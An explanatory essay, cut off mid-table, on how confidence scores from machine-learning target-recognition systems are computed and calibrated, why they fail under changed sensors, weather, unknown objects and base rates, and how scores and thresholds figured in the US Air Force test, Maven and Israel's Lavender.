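# Teaching weapon operators what machine-learning confidence scores mean

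## What a classifier's confidence score is

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a machine-learning model attaches to one of its outputs. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Armed forces use classifiers to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, satellite photographs and radar images. An operator might see a box around a vehicle with the caption "military truck, 0.87". Most people would take this to mean that the vehicle has an 87% chance of being a military truck.

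A confidence score of 0.87 sometimes means that the label has about an 87% chance of being right. This reading holds if somebody has checked many outputs with scores near 0.87 against the truth and found about 87% of them right, and if the image on the screen resembles the images in that check. Nothing in the way a model computes the score guarantees such a result. Even a score that passed the check would concern only the label. Whether anyone may lawfully attack a truck that the model has identified depends on who is using it, what for, and who is nearby, and the score takes none of this into account.

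### From pixels to a score

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for colour. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, starts with a greyscale picture two pixels wide and two high, which gives four numbers, and three possible labels. Suppose the labels are military truck, civilian lorry and bus, and the pixels have brightness 1, 0, 1 and 1. The simplest classifier has four weights for each label, one per pixel. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight and adds up the products. With weights of 2, −1, 1 and 1 for "military truck", the total is 4. Other weights might give 1 for "civilian lorry" and 0 for "bus".

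Engineers call these totals raw outputs, or logits. A deep neural network computes them from the pixels in many layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple extra step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The last layer has one output per label. To set the weights, developers run the network on training images whose labels they know, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), written for non-technical readers, particularly military ones, compares training to fitting a curve through scattered points. The curve has a value everywhere, but it runs close to the truth where the points are dense and may be far off where they are sparse.

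Raw outputs can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

score of label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the raw output for label k, K is the number of labels and e is about 2.718. For raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounding makes them add up to 1.01). The screen shows the label with the highest score, along with that score, as "military truck, 0.94".

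Dividing the three raw outputs by 2 before applying the formula gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the scores become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The picture, network and label are the same, but the top score is 20 points lower. Engineers call the divisor the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, and one below 1 pushes the top score towards 1. A developer can therefore raise or lower the confidence shown in every caption on the operator's screen without changing any labels.

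Softmax scores depend only on the differences between raw outputs. Outputs of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same scores as 4, 1 and 0, although each is 10 lower. Softmax compares the labels on the list with one another, and the scores must sum to 1 even when the object fits none of them. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a study of radar images, found that the system confidently identified a vehicle missing from its library as one it knew.

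Some classifiers calculate their confidence scores differently. In a random forest, a model that combines many small decision trees, the score can be the share of trees that vote for the label. Two products can therefore both display 0.87 but calculate it in unrelated ways. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, review several such methods and describe the results as "simply mathematical outputs", which don't explain why an answer might be wrong.

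### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's scores match its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores 0.8 are correct. An overconfident model's scores are higher than its accuracy, and an underconfident model's scores are lower. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. This is different from the legal duty to tell civilians from combatants, which lawyers call distinction. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

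A model can be well calibrated without its scores separating right outputs from wrong ones, or the reverse. A system that scores every output 0.7 and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an operator decide which outputs to check again. Another system might get 60 outputs in 100 right, scoring those 60 at 0.99 and the 40 wrong ones at 0.90. An operator who knew this could set a threshold at 0.95 and catch every error. An operator who read 0.90 as a 90% chance of being right would expect about four errors among those 40 outputs, but all 40 are wrong.

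A reliability diagram shows how well a model's confidence scores are calibrated. The tester sorts outputs into score bands, then plots each band's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis. Points for a calibrated model fall on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. A basic diagram doesn't show how many outputs are in each band, so a large gap between score and accuracy may come from only a few cases.

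Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes care of that by weighting each band by its size:

ECE = sum over bands of (outputs in band / all outputs) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a tester has 100 detections. Sixty score 0.9, and 42 of those (70%) are correct, a gap of 0.20. Forty score 0.6, and 22 of those (55%) are correct, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, an ECE of 0.14 on a data sheet does not show whether the scores run too high or too low. It also averages the worst band with the better ones. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points to the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which here is 0.20.

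All of these figures are averages, and accuracy on a particular kind of case can be very different. Suppose that 40 of the 60 detections scored 0.9 were truck detections on open road, of which 38 were correct, and the other 20 were truck detections under trees, of which 4 were correct. The band is 70% accurate overall, but 95% accurate on the road and 20% accurate under trees. If the developer lowered the displayed score from 0.9 to 0.7, the band's calibration gap would disappear, but the score would still be far too high for an operator judging a detection under trees.

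Measurements on real models show this kind of unevenness. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Kuppers, 2020) reports that one detector's calibration error depended strongly on where the object lay in the picture. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) covers seven models that rebuild a scene's shape from images. A two-number correction removed most of their overconfidence for a dataset as a whole but did not fit individual scenes, because the spread of errors varied between scenes.

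Even when each output is likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct falls as their number grows. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that was 95% accurate on each image patch and had to judge items of up to 30 patches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. The same calculation applies to an operator who accepts 30 boxes in a shift, each with a calibrated score of 0.95.

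### Scores from object detectors

A plain classifier assigns a label to a picture, but a targeting system usually has to find the object first. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on synthetic aperture radar (which builds images from radar echoes), divides target recognition into detection, which locates regions that may contain a target, and classification, which names the target. An object detector does both and produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a score.

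A detector's confidence score has to account for more than a classifier's, because the detector may draw a box where there is no object or place it badly around a real one. Detectors handle this differently. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, adds "background" to the list of labels in its softmax. Recent detectors in the YOLO family convert each raw output z separately with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the scores for different labels need not sum to 1. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, describes detector confidence as "entangled with localization quality and background imbalance".

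Testers need a rule for when a detection counts as correct. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a common one, which requires the label to match and the overlap between the detector's box and the true box to exceed 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If a detector is calibrated under this rule, 87% of the detections it scores at 0.87 are correct.

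The overlap test is harsh on small targets. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied people in infrared images from drones, where a person typically fills a box of about 12 by 19 pixels and sometimes only 4 by 12. Moving a 4-by-12 box two pixels sideways and one pixel down reduces its overlap with the original to 0.30, which fails the test, while a 32-by-96 box moved by the same amount still has an overlap of 0.87. Of the boxes that failed the overlap test with no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% passed an alternative test based on the distance between the boxes and the difference in their sizes. That share depends on where the pass mark is set, but the effect of a small shift on overlap does not. The detector's calibration error was 0.065 to 0.069, depending on how much clutter surrounded the person. A common training method that adjusts scores towards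 the pass-or-fail result of the overlap test increased the error in every group of images, because it lowered the scores of boxes that were visibly on a person.

An operator needs to know what counted as correct. A box two pixels off is a success if the task is to notice that somebody is there, but it may not be if another system uses the box to aim.

Size affects the score directly in open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever the user types. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three of them on everyday photographs. With one of these, GroundingDINO, and the query wording fixed, the average score was 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones. Finding half of the small objects required a threshold as low as 0.13, compared with 0.48 for large objects. For the same image and the same box, changing the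 query from a specific one such as "a dog" to "an object" lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.19. Scores were below the true hit rate overall, and furthest below it for small objects. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tested detectors of this type on crops, notes that one object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. The thresholds that worked best for its four detectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, so a score of 0.4 that would be borderline on one product is a strong detection on another.

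*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that objects the detector misses have no score, so the usual calibration error excludes them. A detector also doesn't give a probability that a region is empty, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025). This matters for civilian harm because if a detector boxes a truck at 0.87 and misses two people beside it, the caption still reads 0.87 and the screen shows no warning where they are standing.

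### How well calibrated current models are

The idea that neural networks are overconfident goes back largely to Guo and colleagues. Work from 2005 had found that small networks were well calibrated when choosing between two classes. Guo's group compared a five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, compared with about 5% for the older design. Across most of the image and text tasks they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

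Their explanation starts with training, which minimises a quantity called cross-entropy. For each training image, this is minus the natural logarithm of the score on the true label. An image labelled correctly at 0.94 contributes about 0.06, and raising the score to 0.99 cuts that to 0.01. Once a large network gets nearly all its training images right, raising the scores is the main way left to reduce the total. The same weights then produce high scores on new images, including ones the network mislabels. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the fit of the probabilities got worse. They did not claim to have proved the cause, but the 2026 audit of 3D reconstruction models is consistent with their explanation. When its researchers drove the training loss to its optimum, the scores were calibrated on training frames and overconfident on frames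 held out from training.

It is no longer safe to assume that a classifier is overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested older and newer classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in a thousand classes, and found the newer ones underconfident on images like those they were trained on. ConvNeXt, a newer design, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. On four sets of medical images, networks built on convolutions, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Infrared and radar target images are also specialised, and usually scarcer than web photographs. Good calibration on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on these images, and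 I would not expect anyone to predict even whether a classifier will be overconfident or underconfident on them without a test.

Calibration varies even more among detectors. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and first tested them on similar scenes. Three YOLO models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02, Faster R-CNN had 0.20, and DETR, a transformer-based detector, had 0.44. The comparison is not quite fair to the designs, because all five were trained in much the same way and DETR learned poorly, reaching less than half the average precision of the best YOLO model. It still matters to buyers and operators that detectors that draw similar boxes on the same road can attach scores that differ greatly in reliability.

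The YOLO figure can also mislead, because detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, which the 2025 review of calibration metrics counts as a drawback of ECE for detection. Suppose a detector outputs 900 boxes scored 0.02, of which 18 are correct, and 100 boxes scored 0.9, of which 70 are correct. The low-scored boxes have no gap between score and accuracy, the high-scored ones have a gap of 0.20, and the ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, similar to that of the YOLO models. But if the screen shows only boxes above 0.5, the scores the operator sees are all 20 percentage points too high. A tester can avoid this problem by computing ECE only for boxes above the display threshold. ECE also doesn't account for missed objects. At night, the YOLO models' average precision fell by more than half while their ECE stayed near 0.014.

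Vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, can produce more than one number that might serve as a confidence score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied such models in a puzzle task where a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out. The probabilities the models computed for their own output words averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the choices were right, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44. When the researchers instead prompted the models to state a probability for each candidate piece, the ECE fell to 0.15. The scores still separated right choices from wrong ones only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.65.

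### What temperature scaling repairs

Developers usually correct a miscalibrated classifier by choosing the temperature from data. They leave the trained network unchanged, run it on a fresh set of labelled images called the calibration set, and find the single temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on that set. The software then divides every raw output by that temperature before applying softmax. In Guo and colleagues' test, this cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's from 9.4% to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%. ConvNeXt's confidence scores had been too low, so the correction raised them.

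If the 100 detections from earlier are treated as outputs of a two-label classifier, a temperature of 2.6 changes scores of 0.9 to 0.70 and scores of 0.6 to 0.54. The shares correct were 70% and 55%, so the ECE drops from 0.14 to about 0.005. The 36 wrong labels are still wrong, because dividing all raw outputs by the same positive number cannot change which one is largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the labels. With two labels it also keeps every output in the same order of confidence, so discrimination does not change, though with more labels the order can shift somewhat. The detections of trucks under trees would now score 0.70, the same as those of trucks on the road, and would still be correct 20% of the time.

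The result also depends on the calibration set. If the classifier makes no mistakes on it, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 1. Mattei and Loureiro note that a perfect result most likely means the set was too small, in which case the correction adds overconfidence. One safeguard they give is to forbid temperatures below 1, but this leaves an underconfident model uncorrected.

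Temperature scaling is less reliable for detectors. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* found that drawbacks in the method, and in the common ways of measuring its success on detectors, had led researchers to wrong conclusions. The study of empty space tried to recalibrate two detectors so that their scores could serve as probabilities that a region was free of objects. For test boxes of one fixed size, temperature scaling reduced the ECE only from 0.99 to 0.54. Platt scaling, which adds a constant as well as rescaling, reduced it to 0.002, but on boxes of other sizes the error returned to roughly its uncorrected level.

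A temperature fitted on one kind of image can also worsen calibration on another. Hekler and colleagues degraded the ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and simulated weather. Temperature scaling helped at mild levels, but at the two most severe levels it increased the calibration error of EVA, one of the newer classifiers.

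## An Air Force target-recognition test that failed from a new viewing angle

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition model that was right about 25% of the time on images from a new sensor, although its confidence was about 90%. The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson probably spoke at a defence intelligence conference on 6 December. Defense One dates the remarks to a Monday, the photo caption in DVIDS's *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks* (2021) places him at the conference that day, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story in its news digest a week later.

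The Air Force tested a model for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. It first gave the model data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. It then gave the model data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, and accuracy on this second set was "maybe about 25 percent".

Simpson said the model "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", so the 90% was the model's own confidence, not a measured accuracy or the developers' forecast. Some retellings get this wrong. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from the Argentine army's engineering faculty, gives 90% as the model's performance in good conditions, which makes the failure an ordinary drop in accuracy. In Simpson's version, the model's confidence was 90% while three in four of its answers were wrong, so an operator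 watching the scores would have had no sign of trouble.

Defense One does not explain what the 90% measures. It could be the average score, or the share of outputs that scored above some threshold. If it was the average score, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the new images was at least 0.65, the difference between 0.90 and 0.25.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One cites, traces such failures to training sets with too many images of one type or from one angle. Car companies can photograph more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are hard to get.

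The Air Force test used imagery from a new viewing angle. A confidence score can also become unreliable when the sensor, angle and weather all match the original test, if an object appears that the model has no label for or the mix of military and civilian vehicles is different.

### Changed imagery

The Air Force test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from the angle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* isolated the effect of angle, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle taken at four depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down). Every network in this part of the study had the same number of training images. Networks trained at a single angle correctly labelled 83% to 89% of held-out images from that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15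 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

Accuracy fell even further when the scene changed. Networks trained on images of the vehicles on sandstone and bare soil were 97% accurate on held-out images from those scenes, but 23% accurate in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Much of the 97% came from the ground around the vehicle. Networks given only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, still labelled 76% of images from the training scenes correctly, but only 7% from the new ones. Backgrounds can also reveal the labels of military vehicles. On MSTAR, the standard set of radar images of ten such vehicles, a network reached 73% accuracy with the vehicle excluded. A high test result on images from one collection can therefore come largely from terrain that the operator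 will never encounter.

The few published figures on how weather affects military systems are rough. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven, the US military's image-recognition programme, is closer to 60%, and 30% in snow. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapon maker, Matviyuk, who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged", but no measurement accompanies his judgement.

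Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used simulation to make a cleaner comparison in *Multiple Distribution Shift*. They generated drone images of a city and trained one object detector per weather condition. In clear weather, the detector trained on clear weather drew 75% of its boxes correctly and found 62% of the objects. On the hardest of three test sets that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, it drew 16% of its boxes correctly and found 14% of the objects. Detectors trained in a single kind of bad weather drew 40% to 46% of their boxes correctly on that set, but still found only about a quarter of the objects.

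These studies measured accuracy, and a drop in accuracy would do less harm if the confidence scores dropped too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) checked whether the scores do drop. They tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial scenes, which show land use and landscape features, not targets. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, the models were 84% accurate on average, with an ECE of about 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy was 34%, and all but one model had an ECE above 0.2. At the highest level, where cloud covers the whole image, accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Nearly all the models were overconfident, and the gap between score and accuracy grew as the images got worse.

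Pre-training on more relevant images did not make the confidence scores more reliable. At the middle level of cloud, models pre-trained on satellite and aerial images had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for models pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this is because the satellite models' internal features changed less when the image deteriorated, so the layer that computes the score received a weaker signal of the deterioration. Their evidence is a correlation across models, with at least one clear exception, and the two groups also differ in architecture and size.

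Their result also matters to buyers choosing between models, because the 16 models' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images as developers normally do, left the satellite models' ECE under cloud at 0.40.

Confidence scores do not always become less accurate in bad conditions. Mahin and colleagues found that ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR, but stayed low in every kind of weather for the YOLO detectors. Part of that stability may come from the many boxes with near-zero scores, which lower a detector's ECE. Even so, an operator who halved every score in bad weather would make some detectors' scores less accurate while correcting others.

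### Objects the model has no label for

A classifier with labels for ten types of vehicle will still give one of those labels to an eleventh type, and the label's score can be high if the vehicle clearly resembles one of the ten more than the others.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested this with photographs of aircraft. They trained a classifier to recognize 50 types and showed it images of 50 others. The system was supposed to reject any image that scored below a threshold. Of the images of unseen types that scored at least 0.9, it accepted 87% as a known type. That percentage doesn't show how many images of unseen types scored that high. A matching test on birds gives a better idea of the overall risk. The system accepted 16% of all images of unseen species, and 44% of those that scored at least 0.9.

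A stronger network made the problem worse. With an older network, the system accepted and correctly labelled only 10% of the aircraft types it knew, and it accepted 48% of the high-scoring types it had never seen. With the stronger network, those figures rose to 50% and 87%. The stronger network was better at telling aircraft apart, but it also gave higher scores to all of them, including types it had never seen.

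Low raw outputs for every label suggest that the object fits none of them, but softmax discards this information. A method called energy keeps it by taking the exponential of each raw output, adding the results and taking the logarithm of the sum. This gives 4.1 for raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0, and −5.9 for −6, −9 and −10. But on the aircraft, 98% of the high-scoring unseen types passed the energy test at its usual threshold. An unseen transport plane that looks like a C-47 produces large raw outputs as well as a high softmax score.

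The radar study also measured a related error, caused by an incomplete reference library. Its networks learned 30 vehicle types from images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and ten other types from images at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, they recognised the 30 types 69% of the time and the ten types 9% of the time. They mislabelled 90% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30. When no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22%, so adding 60-degree images for most vehicles made recognition of the rest worse. The networks probably learned to associate the look of a steep angle with the vehicles they had seen from that angle. An operator would see a system that usually works at 60 degrees. The study calls these errors confident, but it recorded only the networks' labels, so their confidence scores are unknown.

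### A changed base rate

Suppose a system flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 4% of civilian ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 450 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so 450 of 470 alerts, or 96%, are right. A unit then uses it on a road where 50 vehicles in 1,000 are military. Out of those 1,000, it flags 45 military vehicles and 38 civilian ones, so 45 of 83 alerts, or 54%, are right. The images are as clear as before and the error rate on each kind of vehicle is the same, but a smaller share of alerts is right because far more of the vehicles are civilian.

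The score on a single vehicle changes meaning in the same way. If a score of 0.90 was calibrated in the test, nine vehicles with that score were military for every civilian one. Because the test had equal numbers of both, a military vehicle was nine times as likely as a civilian one to get this score. On the road there are 19 civilian vehicles for every military one, so among vehicles that score 0.90, the ratio of military to civilian is 9 to 19. The chance that one of them is military is 9/28, or 0.32.

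The general rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

Here that gives odds of 9 × (1/19) / 1 = 0.47, or a probability of 32%. This is lower than the 54% for all alerts because many alerts score above 0.90. In the test, alerts were right 96% of the time on average, so an alert at 0.90 was already one of the weaker ones. A vehicle on the road would need a score of 0.994 to have a 90% chance of being military.

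Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. With two labels, dividing the raw outputs can bring 0.90 closer to 0.5 but never below it, and the right answer is 0.32. Getting there requires subtracting a fixed amount, the natural logarithm of 19 (about 2.9), from the difference between the two raw outputs. This subtraction can change the label. At 0.32 the vehicle is more likely to be civilian than military, although the caption still reads "military truck".

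The calculation requires an estimate of the base rate, which nobody can read off a screen and which may change between morning and afternoon on the same road. If an intelligence officer can only estimate that 2% to 10% of the vehicles are military, a score of 0.90 from the balanced test means a probability of only 0.16 to 0.50 that the vehicle is military.

The calculation also assumes that vehicles of each kind look the same as they did in the test. If civilians in the new area drive old army lorries, the system will flag more than 4% of civilian vehicles, and the true chance will be below 0.32. If the military vehicles there have camouflage nets, the system may miss more of them. A move to a new region often changes both the imagery and the base rate, but the odds rule corrects only for the base rate.

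### How far warning systems help

Developers try to catch unfamiliar images with out-of-distribution detection, a second calculation that measures how far an input is from the training data. Companies already sell it for military use. Unmanned Systems Technology describes a target-recognition product from Sightline Intelligence that rejects unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing them into a category. The article doesn't report how many unfamiliar inputs the product catches or how many familiar objects it wrongly rejects.

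In the aircraft experiment, Chen and colleagues built such a filter, which compares an image with the training images of the label it received and with the training data as a whole. The filter cut the share of high-scoring unseen aircraft that got through to 7%, but it also rejected 70% of the images of aircraft types the classifier did know. Plain softmax scores, at their usual threshold, rejected 48% of those images.

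Even a good warning will often be false when the objects it is meant to flag are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 objects are of an unknown type, and a warning appears for 90% of them and for 5% of the known ones. It will appear 67 times, and 49 of those will be false alarms.

In the most relevant test, US Navy and Air Force researchers Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*) trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images of ten vehicles with heavy noise added. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then checked four copies in detail with an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how far the network's internal description of an image, a list of 256 numbers, is from that of the closest training image. They set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of images like those in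 training.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise, as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar, similar elevation angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar, elevation angle of about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, so it can detect inputs unrelated to the task. It was much less useful for radar images of vehicles. It flagged most of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks labelled almost perfectly, but far fewer of the real images, on which the networks made more mistakes. At the new elevation angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate of the four. Across all 50 networks, the share of images flagged at that angle had almost no correlation with accuracy.

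The flag was somewhat useful within one set of images. On the real radar images taken at a similar elevation, the weakest of the four networks correctly labeled 76% of unflagged images and 52% of flagged ones. An operator could reasonably look harder at flagged images, but about a quarter of the unflagged images were mislabeled.

At the new angle, average accuracy per vehicle type ranged from 11% to 96% across the 50 networks, which all had the same design and training data. The test set was small, with 114 images of two vehicles, which exaggerates the differences. Still, one network's result from a new angle, like the one in Simpson's story, is weak evidence about the next version of the same product, so a unit that receives an update needs a new test.

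A second score can fail along with the first because both usually come from the same internal features. Lehmann and colleagues observed that the features in most of the satellite models barely changed when cloud covered the scene. In that case, the distance to the training images may barely change either. If the features change a great deal for harmless reasons, such as missing noise, the detector flags images that the network labels correctly. Developers also set the threshold using images they already have, and field images may differ in ways they did not anticipate.

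The original score works no better as a warning. Lehmann and colleagues tried setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest scores, as a unit might when it sends doubtful cases to an analyst. The benefit shrank to nothing as the images got worse, because many wrong answers had high scores. They also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

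Checks that use knowledge from outside the network look more promising, though only for some errors. Ngu and colleagues applied rules that discard suspicious boxes, for example when a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap. For the clear-weather detector on the hardest test set, the share of boxes that were correct rose from 16% to 54%. Discarding boxes cannot recover missed objects, and the share of objects found slipped from 14% to 13%. The rules made no difference to the detectors trained on rain, fog or falling leaves.

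Recalibration also can't help with objects the detector misses, because they have no score to correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a team that refitted a driving detector's scores and improved their calibration in fog, though fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. When another team moved a detector to a new set of driving scenes, most of its errors were missed objects.

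The simplest check for a new viewing angle is to compare it with the angles in the training images, which requires no second score. The aircraft or satellite records the angle of every image, and the developer knows which angles the training images cover. The radar study proposes computing the difference for each candidate vehicle and sending the image to an analyst when the difference is large. Its results suggest that 15 degrees is large enough. A display could check the sensor and the weather in the same way if it had a record of the conditions in which someone has measured the system's accuracy. In the Air Force test, these checks would have flagged both the new sensor and the near-vertical view before the model produced a score.

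None of these checks would detect a changed base rate, because each vehicle on the road looks just like the vehicles in the test. Only someone who knows what kind of traffic uses the road can correct for it.

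## Scores and thresholds in Lavender and Maven

Israel's Lavender rates people, and the US military's Maven detects objects in drone video and satellite images. Both have been used in war, and journalists have published enough to trace part of the process that leads from a score or label to a strike. Most of the evidence on Lavender comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military denies central parts of it. The number of US strikes that Maven has aided is classified.

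### How Lavender rates people

Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. By their account, it rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A person rated above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names, most of them supposed junior militants.

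Lavender's developers started with people the army already believed were militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the method as positive-unlabeled learning, based on a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The lecture was about a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology. In this method, some people in the training data are labeled "militant" and far more have no label. Those without a label may be civilians, or militants nobody has found. The algorithm looks for features that are more common in the labeled group and gives high ratings to people with many of them. A book by the unit's commander gives examples of features for a system of this kind, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

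Such a rating ranks people by how much they resemble the known examples. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe a statistical "likeness" that the software converts to a scale of 1 to 100. Converting likeness into a probability would take one more figure, which the army could only guess. Suppose 1,000 people share a pattern of phone use, 300 of them are militants, and the army knows of 60. An algorithm that learns to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones will find that 6% of people with this pattern have the label, although 30% are militants. If the known militants are a random sample of all militants, the correction is simple:

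chance of being a militant = chance of having the label / share of militants who have the label

In this example, the result is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.30. But the divisor, the share of militants the army has identified, depends on how many remain unidentified. If the army believed it had identified one in ten militants instead of one in five, the same data would give 0.60.

The known militants were probably not a random sample either. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and these were the people it now wanted Lavender to find. If the training examples were mostly senior men, a junior fighter who seldom used a phone could easily score lower than a civilian whose job involved calling Hamas officials.

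Some of the labels were also doubtful. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. An algorithm trained on their calls and messages will tend to give high ratings to other civilians who communicate in the same way. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using an operative's old phone.

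### A threshold that moved

In the 2023 lecture, the Unit 8200 officer said of the tool's output, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." B. told Abraham that during the war, the army lowered this threshold on days when it ran out of targets with high enough ratings, and that superiors kept shouting for more targets. The demand reached the top of government, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay that retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. In that account, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

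Lowering a threshold adds people whom the system itself ranks as less likely to be militants. If the ranking is any good, the error rate of the whole list goes up. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Threshold | People on the list | Militants among them | Share of the list correct | Share correct among those just added |
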